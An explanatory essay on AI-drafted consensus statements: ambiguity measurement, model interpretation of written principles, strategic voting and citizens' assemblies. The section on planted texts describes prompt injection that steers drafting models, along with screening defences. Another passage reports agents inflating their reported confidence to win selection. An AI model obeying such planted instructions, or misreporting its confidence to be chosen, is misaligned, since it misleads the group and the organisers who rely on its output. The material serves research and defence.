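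Vague wording can win agreement without anybody intending it. The Habermas Machine's reward model learned to predict which statements people would rank highly, and a simulated election uses those predictions to select drafts. If readers tend to interpret vague wording in their own favour, vague drafts will win more often, and a drafting model trained further on the winners would write more of them. Legislators sometimes use the same effect on purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) points out that legislators are more willing to vote for a statute that has several possible meanings, because each can hold to the one she prefers.

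The dispute returns when somebody has to apply the text. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* gives the example of Quebec, which rejected sovereignty by about one percentage point in a 1995 referendum. The question left doubt about what a Yes vote would have authorised. Canada has since given its House of Commons the power to judge whether such a question is clear before anyone votes.

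### Four ways to leave a question open

| How the text leaves a question open | Example | What remains unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness: a word has no sharp boundary | "Mature 16-year-olds should vote." | How much maturity is enough |
| Ambiguity: the words have two or more distinct meanings | "Sixteen-year-olds should vote once schools have taught politics." | Whether each voter needs the lessons, or schools only need to have started offering them |
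| Generality: the text is clear, but many different measures would satisfy it | "Sixteen-year-olds should have some formal say in public decisions." | Whether to give them votes, youth councils or consultations |
| Deliberate silence: the text omits a point that its writers know people dispute | "Schools should teach politics." | The voting age |

An editor can replace a vague word with a threshold, choose one reading of an ambiguous phrase, or add detail to a general one. If a statement is silent on a point, the group has to settle that point before an editor can add it. Researchers often use "ambiguity", "vagueness" and "specificity" for much the same property.

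Legal researchers also distinguish a reader who finds a text unclear from several readers who are each sure of incompatible meanings. An unsure reader has a reason to mark the text down or write a critique. Amir and Dee are each sure of their own reading, so neither has a reason to complain.

### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case for leaving some things unsaid. He observed that people often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Some want to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, others because they value stable ecosystems, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can all support one law as long as nobody insists on writing the reason into it. Sunstein thought that judges and citizens often do well to keep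 quiet about their deeper theories, because this saves time and spares people who lose a case from also losing a public argument about their whole outlook.

Rawls's overlapping consensus also lets people agree for different reasons, but it concerns the principles of a whole society. Sunstein was mostly interested in agreement on particular decisions and modest rules.

Sunstein distinguished these agreements from the opposite pattern, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, most Americans favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. The voting-age session shows the same contrast. The statement "Sixteen-year-olds should vote in council elections in two counties for four years" gives no reason. Amir might sign it because he thinks it fair, Ewan because he wants evidence, and Dee because she expects the trial to fail, but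 all three know what will happen. "Wait until young people are ready" gives a reason that all three can share but leaves open what will happen. Sunstein's argument supports the first statement much better than the second.

Open wording also lets a rule adapt to unforeseen circumstances and gives judges and agencies room to treat unusual cases sensibly. But whoever applies an open rule decides what it means. Courts limit this power through precedent, appeals and legislators' records of their intentions. He and colleagues argue that developers who train AI systems on written rules have no comparable safeguards. A Habermas Machine statement at least comes with the members' paragraphs and critiques, which show what each of them had in mind.

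### Measuring disagreement over cases

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* introduces DELTA, which scores a text by how much people disagree when they apply it. The organiser gathers concrete cases and a varied set of raters. For each case, every rater says whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it.

The measure needs both questions because a text may have no bearing on a case. Suppose a school's rule is "students cannot use AI for their homework", and a student uses AI to quiz herself on the course. A rater may feel unable to say either that the rule permits this or that it prohibits it. A rater who thinks the policy permits the case counts as 1, one who thinks it prohibits the case counts as 0, and one who answers no to both questions counts as 0.5. If x is the average over all raters, the disagreement on that case is

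4x(1 − x)

If half of the raters think the policy permits the case and half think it prohibits it, x is 0.5 and the disagreement is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the maximum. If nine out of ten think it permits the case, x is 0.9 and the disagreement is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. If everyone gives the same definite answer, the disagreement is 0. The disagreement is twice the chance that two randomly drawn verdicts conflict. The DELTA score is the average over all cases, so it depends on which cases and raters the organiser chose. It can rank policies that went through the same exercise, but it can't show that a policy is ambiguous in general.

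A text that doesn't address a case can also get the maximum score. If all ten raters say that the policy neither permits nor prohibits it, x is again 0.5 although nobody disagrees, so the score doesn't distinguish silence from conflict. The formula does split into two parts, one for raters who can't decide and one for raters who contradict one another. A report would have to give the two parts separately to distinguish Sunstein's kind of silence from Amir and Dee's kind of misunderstanding.

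Collecting human judgments for hundreds of texts is expensive, so the researchers also built a version in which language models write the cases and replace the human raters. To get difficult cases, they gave a model two versions of a policy and asked it for situations that comply with one and violate the other.

They compared the simulated scores with people's on 20 university speech policies they had written. These ranged from a ban on speech that is intended and likely to cause imminent lawless action to "The university affirms its commitment to truth". The cases came from 20 real campus controversies. Thirty Americans, split evenly between Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged each policy. The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order. This is a moderate match, and the test covered only one subject. Scores based on how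 concrete the words were, or on a language model's direct rating of the text, matched people's scores much less closely.

The researchers then built a set of 20 statements modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Ten sounded vague but dealt with features of a proposal that both sides would recognise, and ten sounded precise but relied on terms that the two sides understood differently. The simulated version of DELTA ranked the ten vague-sounding statements as the least ambiguous, while models that rated the texts directly ranked the set in almost the reverse order. The researchers designed the set to expose the weakness of direct ratings, so it is weak evidence of how often they fail. But people can also mistake a precise tone for a precise commitment. The researchers give the example of a rule that new commercial buildings must have net-zero emissions from the date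 of completion. A developer might count carbon offsets bought abroad, while a climate campaigner would not.

### Did vaguer statements win more support?

The researchers expected more ambiguous statements to be better at bridging opinion groups. They first examined four Polis conversations, one about regulating Uber in Taiwan and three from the public consultation around Austria's climate assembly. They scored each statement for bridging by the lower of the two opinion groups' agreement rates, much as Remesh does. No conversation showed a stable tendency for more ambiguous statements to bridge better. In the one about energy, ambiguous statements seemed to do slightly worse.

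They also scored 612 winning statements, both first and revised versions, from the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly. Among groups that started with members on both sides, the share of people who disagreed hardly changed as ambiguity rose. The share who strongly agreed fell markedly, while mild agreement and neutral answers together rose by about the same amount. Vaguer statements seem to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

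This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, and some of it comes from text that a model drafted and a reward model selected. But the comparison covers only winning statements, which can hide an effect of vagueness. In an invented example, one group is close to a definite agreement and would rate a precise draft 6.5 on average and a vague one 5.5, so the precise draft wins. A second group is deeply split and would rate a precise draft 3.5 and a vague one 5, so the vague draft wins. The vaguer winner has the lower rating, even though vagueness raised the second group's rating by 1.5 points. The published data also include ratings of the losing finalists, so researchers could compare vaguer and more precise drafts that the same people read.

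The results also depend on the drafter. All 612 statements came from one system, built on a 2022 language model, that could choose from only a limited number of drafts. They show the average effect of vagueness, but a system strongly optimized for endorsement would select the few vague phrases that everybody endorses, even if most vague phrases win no one's endorsement.

Simulated raters supplied all the ambiguity scores in these tests, and the researchers did not check those scores against people's judgments. One simulated rater for the British question about prison numbers was a Michigan homeowner worried about her property tax. The Polis statements were also machine translations. Errors in the scores tend to pull correlations towards zero, so the lack of a relationship is weaker evidence than it would be with accurate scores.

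If strong agreement does fade as wording gets vaguer, the choice of endorsement measure affects what an AI drafter learns. Blander texts would lower its reward if it is trained on the average rating, but not if it is trained on the share of people who agree.

### How models apply written principles

Developers train AI systems on lists of principles, often called constitutions, and some have asked the public to help write them. People might agree on such a list while models apply the same wording in different ways.

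Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, studied principles that language models had extracted from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. A typical one is "Select the response that provides a conclusive and meaningful resolution." They gave the same principles to six models and asked which answer each principle favoured. When two models both classed a principle as applicable, they chose the same answer about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Rerunning a single model produced the same choice only about 80 per cent of the time, so much of the disagreement is inconsistency within each model, and the rest reflects different readings.

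A list of principles also doesn't specify how to combine them. Clifford and colleagues compared a model that read the whole list and picked an answer with a simple majority vote among the verdicts on each principle. The two methods used the same principles but agreed 73 per cent of the time. Removing weak principles and rewriting doubtful ones raised this to 78 per cent, but agreement between different models on single principles barely changed. Similarly, a group that endorses "protect people's privacy" and "prevent serious harm" hasn't agreed what to do when the two conflict.

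He and colleagues tested rules that people wrote. They adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and asked five language models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models split over the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" in over 85 per cent of conversations.

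They then tried rewriting rules to narrow the range of readings. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged conversations under each wording in twelve different ways, for instance by reading the rule narrowly or broadly. The researchers kept wordings under which the verdicts agreed, measuring disagreement from 0 (full agreement) to 1 (an even split). Replacing the rule "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity" with "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" reduced disagreement from 0.413 to 0.033. Telling the models how to read a rule, without changing its wording, also helped, though less reliably.

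A rule can become easier to apply consistently because it requires less. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the revision only forbids responses that "promote or condone" them. A soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so models can differ over whether it follows the original rule, but it clearly follows the revised one. Some of the improvement in consistency probably comes from revised rules that ordinary replies satisfy automatically. Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a history essay that describes torture without condemning it might follow the revised rule and not the original. If a group had endorsed the original, the organiser would have to ask its members whether they also endorse the revision.

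### Scoring a text apart from its support

An organiser can also judge a statement's content separately from its popularity. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, did this with 44 university students who used a platform to practise finding consensus. The students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should favour domestic job applicants. A language model predicted how strongly each of 90 people, whom an AI had interviewed earlier, would support each draft. The students had the same incentive as a drafter trained on endorsement, because those whose drafts won the most predicted support received a $50 bonus.

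Ravi and colleagues therefore scored the statements on four other qualities: whether they were genuine proposals, how specific they were, whether they gave reasons, and whether they acknowledged different perspectives. Students who could hear clips of the interviewees explaining themselves wrote statements that acknowledged other perspectives significantly better than those of students who saw only the predicted levels of support.

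This was a small preliminary study. The specificity score is more useful here because a statement can acknowledge both sides without committing to anything. The platform saved every revision, so researchers could check whether students gained predicted support by removing detail. A score for wording alone would still miss terms like "net-zero", which look specific but turn out to be vague when applied.

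### Endorsing the text, then judging cases

A direct test would have people endorse a statement and then apply it. The five participants first rate the statement about waiting until young people are ready, and all give it a 6. The organiser then shows them concrete cases and asks whether the statement permits each one, prohibits it or leaves it open. Researchers in the DELTA study told people to apply each policy like a referee, setting aside whether they liked the policy or the speech in question, and the same instruction would suit this test. The answers below are invented.

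| Case | Permits | Prohibits | Leaves open | x | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A council lets 16-year-olds vote next May, after a term of politics lessons | Amir, Beth, Ewan | Colin, Dee | – | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| Parliament lowers the age to 16 for every election next month | – | All five | – | 0 | 0 |
| Parliament rules out any change for twenty years | Colin, Dee | Amir, Beth | Ewan | 0.5 | 1 |

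The average is 0.65, so the five disagreed a good deal even though they all endorsed the statement. They did all reject a sudden nationwide change, and a redrafted statement could keep that point.

The organiser should then ask each member what they want to happen in each case. If Amir and Dee both read the statement as allowing what they want, their agreement was only verbal. If Dee reads it as permitting the council's plan, dislikes the plan and still rates the statement 6, her agreement is real. Finally, the members see how the others applied the statement and rate it again. Dee's rating might fall to 3, or she might keep her 6 because she would rather leave the question to Parliament.

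Most of the practical difficulties are in choosing the cases, because easy ones would make any text look clear. An organiser could use the DELTA researchers' technique of looking for situations that the winning draft permits and a losing draft prohibits, and could also let members submit the cases that worry them most. In the campus study, people typically took 18 minutes to apply two policies to 20 cases each, so testing one statement might add nine minutes to a round that now takes fifteen.

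Five people are also too few for a stable score. On the campus policies, about eight simulated raters and fifteen cases were enough to closely reproduce the full ranking. An organiser could add readers who had no part in the drafting, which would also show how the text reads to someone who has to apply it without having been in the session. Simulated readers would be cheaper, but a drafter rewarded for a low DELTA score might learn wording that simulated readers agree on and real people do not.

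## Strategic participation

The tests described so far rely on people answering honestly. But Amir prefers one of the drafts, and he may get a result closer to it by misreporting his views. In a system like the Habermas Machine, he has four chances to do so.

| Where | What a participant might do | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion | Write a more extreme paragraph than he believes, or address the model instead of the group | Which drafts exist, and how the reward model predicts he would rank them |
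| Rating or ranking | Put a strong rival last | Which draft wins |
| Critique | Present a mild dislike as a grave objection | How the drafter revises the winner |
| Accounts | Take part several times under different names | Everything above |

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes sincere input, and that its statements may not reflect the group's real common ground if people misrepresent their opinions.

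### Lying on the ballot

In the earlier table of ratings, Amir gave 7 to statement A, 5 to B and 6 to C. Under the average rule, C wins with 5.6, ahead of A with 5.0. If Amir lowers his ratings of B and C to 1 and keeps A at 7, C's average falls to 4.6 and A wins.

Under maximin, B wins if everyone rates honestly, because nobody rates it below 5. Amir likes B least, and if he rates it 1, C wins with a lowest rating of 4. He can do even better by also rating C at 1. A then wins with a lowest rating of 2, even though two members reject it and the rule is meant to protect the least satisfied member.

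| Rule | Honest result | Amir rates B at 1 | Amir rates B and C at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | C | C | A |
| Maximin | B | C | A |
| Nash welfare | C | C | A |
| Bridging, with the same two groups | B | B | B |
| Schulze | A | A | A |
| Proportional veto core, equal weights | C | C | C |

The rules in the bottom three rows are unaffected by how low a score Amir gives. Under the veto core, giving C a 1 only places it below A, where he already ranked it, and Colin and Dee can block A whatever he does. None of the five can gain here by misreporting a ranking to the veto core. Dee would like B to win, but Amir, Beth and Ewan block it without her, and Colin already has his favourite.

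### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers

The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that any rule for choosing a winner from people's rankings will, in some situation, let somebody do better by submitting a false ranking, if the rule meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry lists them: the rule must accept any rankings people might have, at least three options must be able to win, there must always be a single winner, and no one person may get their favourite every time.

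The theorem therefore covers the Schulze method with a tie-breaking rule, and any procedure that picks one statement from the veto core. Gibbard also proved a more general result for every form of ballot, including ratings. If there is no dictator and more than two outcomes are possible, a person's best ballot sometimes depends on what the others do. Neither result implies that such situations are common, or that people notice them.

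The nine-person cycle from the discussion of the Schulze method shows how it can happen. Suppose four people rank the statements X, Y, Z, three rank them Z, X, Y and two rank them Y, Z, X. The Schulze method elects X, which the last two people like least. If both move Z to the top, Z beats each of the others 5 to 4 and wins. The philosophers Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees see nothing wrong with this. They call it sincere manipulation, because the two are backing a compromise they truly prefer to the statement that would otherwise win. Tessler and colleagues also note that strategic voting sometimes helps people build coalitions. Amir's 1 for C is harder to defend, since he is burying a statement he would be glad to sign.

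A veto allows a different kind of manipulation. Suppose Amir and Beth alone must choose among three equally weighted statements, and each can block one. Amir ranks them X, Y, Z and Beth ranks them Y, X, Z. If both report their rankings honestly, both block Z and the core contains X and Y. If Amir instead claims to like Y least, he blocks Y, leaves Z for Beth to block, and gets X for certain. But if Beth also lies and claims to like X least, they block each other's favourites and end up with Z, which both like least.

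*Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) proves that a pessimistic voter, who judges a set of possible winners by the worst one in it, can compute such a ballot efficiently. Recent work has mostly set the problem aside. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) proposes several blocking rules related to the veto core, but it assumes truthful voters and leaves their incentives for later research.

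Each way around the theorem narrows what the group can decide. With only two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. The Habermas Machine's final choice, between the first winning statement and the revised one, is of this kind. Participants have no reason to lie at that step alone, but the two statements come from earlier stages that can be manipulated.

The second way round works when the options lie on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose the five propose voting ages of 16, 16, 17, 18 and 18. The average and the median (the middle value) are both 17. Dee, who wants 18, can move the average to exactly 18 by proposing 23, but the median stays at 17. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025), which is about deriving a community's standards from its members' standards, therefore advises against averaging when people care about the outcome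 and can misrepresent their views. Statements rarely fit on a line, because a text about local trials, school lessons and adulthood can differ from another in several ways at once.

A third way to discourage lying is a lottery, in which an organiser draws one member at random and adopts her favourite statement. Nobody then gains by lying about their favourite, but the group gets one person's preferred text instead of a consensus statement.

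### Openings that free text adds

The theorem assumes a fixed list of candidates. In the Habermas Machine, the list and the predicted votes on it depend on the opinions participants write, so a misleading opinion affects both before anyone votes.

Suppose Dee would accept local trials but writes that she could never support any change. The drafter may produce more texts close to her stated position. But the reward model will probably predict that she ranks every trial text near the bottom, which could remove those texts before the group votes. She gains if the drafter responds strongly, but otherwise she has helped eliminate the compromise she would have accepted, and the other four may choose a text that is worse for her.

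Dee doesn't know how likely her bluff is to work, and this uncertainty gives the system some protection. Tessler and colleagues say that the system's complexity makes the effects of strategic behaviour hard to predict, but that some people may learn to manipulate the result through repeated use, even without understanding how it works. Their proposal to show participants the reward model's predictions, so that they can correct mistakes, would make this learning easier. Dee could see how the model predicts she would vote and "correct" the prediction in whichever direction suits her.

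### Why overstating a critique can pay

Participants have the clearest incentive to exaggerate at the critique stage. The revised statements gave minorities more than their proportional weight, so participants who notice this have a reason to present themselves as dissenters.

In a toy model of where that could lead, 0 stands for "keep the age at 18" and 1 for "votes at 16". Amir, Beth and Ewan are at 1, and Colin and Dee are at 0. The first statement is at the group's average, 0.6. The revision weights each member's view by 1 plus the strength of their objection, which ranges from 0 to 3.

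| Objections | Position of the revised statement |
| --- | --- |
| Colin and Dee object honestly at strength 1 | 0.43 |
| Dee claims strength 3 | 0.33 |
| Amir answers by also claiming strength 3 | 0.50 |
| All five claim strength 3 | 0.60 |

Once everyone exaggerates their objections, the text ends up as it was before anyone did, but the drafter can no longer tell a grave objection from a trivial one. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes critiques could supply the personal objections Scanlon's test requires.

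In the real procedure, unlike the toy model, the group votes on the revision, so one that gives too much to a single critic can lose. Dee's best strategy would be to exaggerate as much as she can while three members still prefer the new text, but she can't know where that limit is. The vote limits exaggeration least in evenly divided groups, where a critic needs to win over only one or two people.

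No published experiment seems to have tested whether people overstate critiques when doing so benefits them. Tessler and colleagues call for research on what rational strategic behaviour would look like in such a system, how likely it is, and how to detect insincere input. They also recommend red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break the system.

The nearest evidence comes from AI agents. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) held an agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence fixed and asked it to report its confidence under different rewards. When the reward depended only on being selected, reported confidence was 0.218 higher on a 0-to-1 scale than under a neutral request, and 95.8 per cent of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. A scoring rule that rewarded accurate confidence cut the rise to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent still crossed. These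 results don't show how people behave, but they matter for platforms like Habermolt, where agents write the opinions and might exaggerate their users' views without being asked.

Researchers could cheaply test whether people misrepresent their views in critiques. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* had groups divide real donation money under rules designed to reward honest choices, but it was a study of facilitation, not lying. In the new test, some groups would earn money for moving the final text towards a position they had stated privately beforehand, and others would earn a flat fee. Researchers would then compare the critiques with the private statements.

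### Extra accounts

A second account helps under almost any rule that counts participants. In the voting-age example, A wins under the Schulze method because three people prefer it to everything else. If Dee opens two more accounts and votes the same way from all three, B and C each beat A by 4 to 3, and C beats B by 4 to 3. The winner is then C, which Dee rates a 4, instead of A, which she rates a 2.

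Rules that protect minorities are no safer, because they give groups power in proportion to their size. If five statements represent 100 accounts, any 20 accounts that share a view are entitled to one of the statements. One person who controls 20 accounts has the same claim, and a language model could write 20 different paragraphs for those accounts in a minute.

### Texts planted to steer the drafter

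A participant can also submit text meant to direct the model instead of an opinion. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tests this kind of attack using opinions from the Habermas Machine study. For 62 policy questions, the researchers replaced one participant's opinion with a planted text. Seven small language models wrote consensus statements with and without the planted text, and a classifier recorded whether each statement supported the policy, opposed it or took no clear side.

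When the planted text favoured the policy, 79.2 per cent of neutral statements and 58 per cent of opposing ones became supportive. Texts against the policy turned 49.2 per cent of neutral statements and 35.3 per cent of supportive ones against it. All seven models were susceptible, to varying degrees, and each did worse on neutral statements, which tend to come from the closely divided groups that most need a mediator.

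Attacks that gave the models orders worked better than emotional appeals or false evidence. This suggests that the models are vulnerable more because they fail to separate participants' contributions from the organiser's instructions than because they are easy to persuade. In nearly all the models, attacks favouring the positions of right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than those favouring left-wing pro-independence parties, so equally skilled attacks could help one side more than the other.

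The researchers tried adding defences, one after another, to one of the models, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Defence | Statements whose stance changed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 57.9% |
| Another model screens the opinions and deletes planted ones | 47.7% |
| The system also reduces each opinion to a stance and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| The drafter also learns, through training, to count the stances before writing | 20.2% |

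In the second row, the screening model caught more than 99 per cent of the planted texts and flagged no genuine opinions, yet nearly half the statements still changed stance. The researchers had allowed for the missing opinion, so much of the remaining change probably occurred because the model writing the statements is unreliable at stating a majority view. They had also kept only cases in which the undisturbed statement matched the majority, so a model that was sometimes right by luck would look worse on a second attempt. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the 57.9 per cent the planted texts caused, although the shifts in the direction of the attack show that they had some effect.

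Even when there was no attack, the full defence changed the stance of about 15 per cent of statements. It also trains the drafter to side with the majority, which would be a poor rule for a system meant to write statements that a minority can endorse. The researchers warn that attackers can study any published detector and write texts that evade it.

These models were small and produced one statement at a time. The Habermas Machine runs a simulated election and then holds real votes, so in a group of five with one attacker, the other four would have the chance to reject a draft that ignored them. But if those four are split evenly, two of them may be quite happy with a draft that has shifted toward their view.

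### Remedies

The easiest fix is to ask for rankings, which limit exaggeration because Amir can't place a rival statement lower than last. Tessler and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer rankings to the ratings used in the 2022 system, which may be more vulnerable to people who dramatically overstate how much they like or dislike an option. But rankings don't stop people from writing insincere paragraphs or critiques.

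Inviting a random sample keeps organised groups from flooding a consultation. If campaigners make up 2 per cent of the population, an open website might attract mostly campaigners, while a random sample of 100 would contain about two. But if the organiser splits the sample into groups of five, roughly one group in ten will include a campaigner, and one person has a lot of influence in a group that small. Combining the results of many small groups helps limit this influence, because the campaigner's own group would first have to accept a planted text, and that group's statement would then have to hold up against the others.

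Identity checks help stop people from using multiple accounts, but they reduce privacy somewhat. People write frankly to the Habermas Machine partly because nobody has to know which view is theirs. An organiser can keep most of this benefit by checking identities at registration and storing the opinions under random numbers. Identity checks can't stop a campaign from recruiting real people and giving them all the same paragraph to submit.

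If everyone can read the critiques, Dee would have to defend an exaggerated objection before people who know the subject, and planted text would be easy to spot. But open critiques also show strategic voters what others prefer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with an incentive to vote strategically often don't, because they would need detailed knowledge of others' preferences and the ability to calculate the best false ballot. Publishing the critiques anonymously, and only after the last vote, would avoid most of this problem. But then nobody could answer an objection before it shaped the text, so exposure would mainly deter people who expect to take part again.

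Another approach is to reward honest text. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) describes a method that scores each source by the stances its text takes on particular claims, then uses the score to decide whether to include the source in the summary. Under the paper's assumptions, truthful writing becomes the best strategy. The method is promising for factual claims, where a source can be more or less reliable, but it works poorly for opinions because there is no fact against which to check whether a participant really holds a stated view. A score that treated an unusual view as a sign of unreliability would exclude the people a consensus process most needs to hear.

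The last option is to limit how far any one person can move the result. The theory for this is most developed for the training of AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind of answer people prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single strategic rater can do almost unlimited damage to an existing method in the worst case. In its example, a rater who disagrees with all the others steers the model by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody. The paper also cites earlier work showing that the standard training method in effect combines people's choices by the Borda count. Under that rule, A and C tie in the five-person example, and Amir can break the tie in A's favour by ranking C last.

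Making such training strategyproof, so that no rater can gain by lying, can greatly reduce raters' satisfaction with the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with k raters, any strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction, or 20 per cent with five raters and 1 per cent with 100. These are worst cases, but they rule out a general method that is both strategyproof and always close to the best.

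Their compromise resembles the median in the voting-age example. The method estimates how much each rater values each feature, takes the median for every feature, and then trains the model cautiously to allow for error in the estimates. Raters can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain falls with the square root of the number of comparisons each person supplies, so halving it takes four times as many. The guarantee also assumes that training can adjust each feature separately, which may not be possible for features such as bluntness and kindness.

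### When sincerity is likely

Most people who take part in these studies are probably sincere. The Habermas Machine's participants had about fifteen minutes, could not see one another's rankings and were writing statements that had no legal effect. Lying would have taken effort and gained them almost nothing. The same is probably true of a neighbourhood association choosing the wording of a newsletter.

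People would have more reason to vote strategically if they were setting rules for a widely used AI system. A sentence on how an assistant discusses abortion or a territorial dispute could affect millions of conversations, so parties, companies, religious groups and governments would all have reason to influence it. Such groups would have the resources to take part repeatedly, learn how the system responds, and use AI tools to work out the best ballot. This would remove the ignorance and difficulty that keep ordinary voters honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention raters who misreport their preferences to reinforce narratives they favour. Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would still deliberate in good faith if there were real political stakes, which their experiments could not answer.

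It doesn't help much if most participants remain honest, either. Amir's lie under the average rule works because the other four report what they think. If Colin and Dee had also exaggerated, rating A at 1 and C at 7, C would have won after all, by 5.4 to 4.6.

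## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls as benchmarks of legitimacy

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls pick their participants at random, which keeps organised campaigns from filling them with supporters. They also give participants information, time and a chance to talk to one another. Many researchers treat them as the standard that newer forms of public consultation should meet.

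### How the two institutions work

Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually write to thousands of randomly chosen households and select members from the people who reply, so that the group matches the population by age, sex, region and similar characteristics. Members receive balanced background material and question experts and campaigners from different sides. They discuss the evidence in small groups, where a facilitator makes sure everyone gets to speak, and then vote on recommendations. Most assemblies have 50 to 200 members (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*).

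Ireland set up the best-known citizens' assembly in 2016, with 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge as chair. The assembly spent five weekends on abortion, which the constitution then prohibited in almost all cases. In April 2017, 87 per cent of the members voted against keeping the constitutional clause in full, and 64 per cent wanted abortion to be lawful for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, and the government called a referendum. In May 2018, about 66 per cent of voters voted to remove the clause.

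The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll. Pollsters survey a random sample and invite the same people to spend a weekend together. The participants read a balanced briefing, talk in small moderated groups, question panels of experts and then answer the original survey again. Unlike the members of an assembly, they don't write or vote on a joint text. The difference between the two surveys estimates how public opinion would change if everyone had the same chance to learn about the issue and talk it over.

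Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies held deliberative polls to help plan how they would generate power, with roughly 200 customers at each weekend event. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. The companies added wind power to their plans, and in 1999 the state legislature required 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity within ten years.

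Researchers disagree about how reliably such events improve people's judgement. Enríquez and colleagues write that studies consistently show participants updating their views in response to evidence and recognising concerns they had not considered. In their 2024 Habermas Machine study, Tessler and colleagues describe the literature as mixed. Some assemblies made opinions more alike and others made them more polarised, and decisions sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. So the two institutions are benchmarks mainly because people respect the procedure, and less because it has a proven record of good answers.

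### Fishkin's trilemma

Fishkin also gave the standard account of why these events stay small. He argued that mass participation, political equality and deliberation are all democratic goals, but that any arrangement that secures two of them tends to lose the third. Tessler and colleagues (2026) give an example of each failure. A national election includes everyone and counts their votes equally, but voters may not have thought about the issues. An online forum is open to all and full of argument, but organised interests can dominate it. A deliberative poll treats its participants equally and gets them to think the issue through, but only a few hundred people can attend.

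Holding assemblies repeatedly doesn't solve the problem of limited participation. A town with 100,000 adults that held a new 100-member assembly every month would need about 83 years to include everyone once.

The Habermas Machine seems to escape the trilemma because private sessions with a drafter cost little and every participant's ranking has equal weight. Whether it does depends on how much deliberation remains when someone writes a paragraph, ranks some texts and criticises one of them. If there is very little, the process is closer to an election with better-written options.

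### The virtual assembly

Tessler and colleagues tested the machine in a setting modelled on a citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for such assemblies, provided a sample of 200 UK residents that matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The members met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. Every group discussed the same nine questions, three per session, using the machine's usual procedure. They had no expert testimony or fact-finding phase.

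All the groups answered the same nine questions, so the researchers could check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of a common shift on five of the questions.

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after | Evidence of a shift in ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | Strong |
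| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Marginal |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Marginal |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Marginal |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

These analyses were exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to predictions in advance. If nobody's views had shifted on any question, nine tests at the usual 5 per cent level would still have a 37 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. The results on prisons and asylum are strong enough to remain significant after correcting for this, but the three marginal ones may not be. Support for national pride rose by 15 points, as much as support for prison reform, but the statistical test used the whole rating scale, on which moving from neutral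 to mild agreement is a small change.

The shifts did not all favour one political camp, since easier asylum and more national pride usually appeal to different people. This is some evidence that the drafter was not pushing its own politics. The team found no significant effect when it checked for slanted statements, but it had only about 125 observations here and could have missed a modest slant.

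Participants in a deliberative poll usually learn something between the two surveys, and organisers can attribute this to the briefing and the experts. Members of the virtual assembly learned only what other members and the drafter had written. If several members of a group believed something false about the asylum system, nothing in the procedure would have corrected it. Tessler and colleagues accept that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement, and that the machine cannot check facts. A sample of 200 also leaves a margin of error of about seven points on each figure. The 51 per cent therefore doesn't establish that most UK residents would support easier asylum after the same three hours.

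### What the machine keeps, drops and adds

| Feature | Assembly or deliberative poll | Virtual assembly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random selection | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced briefing | Yes | No |
| Questions to experts | Yes | No |
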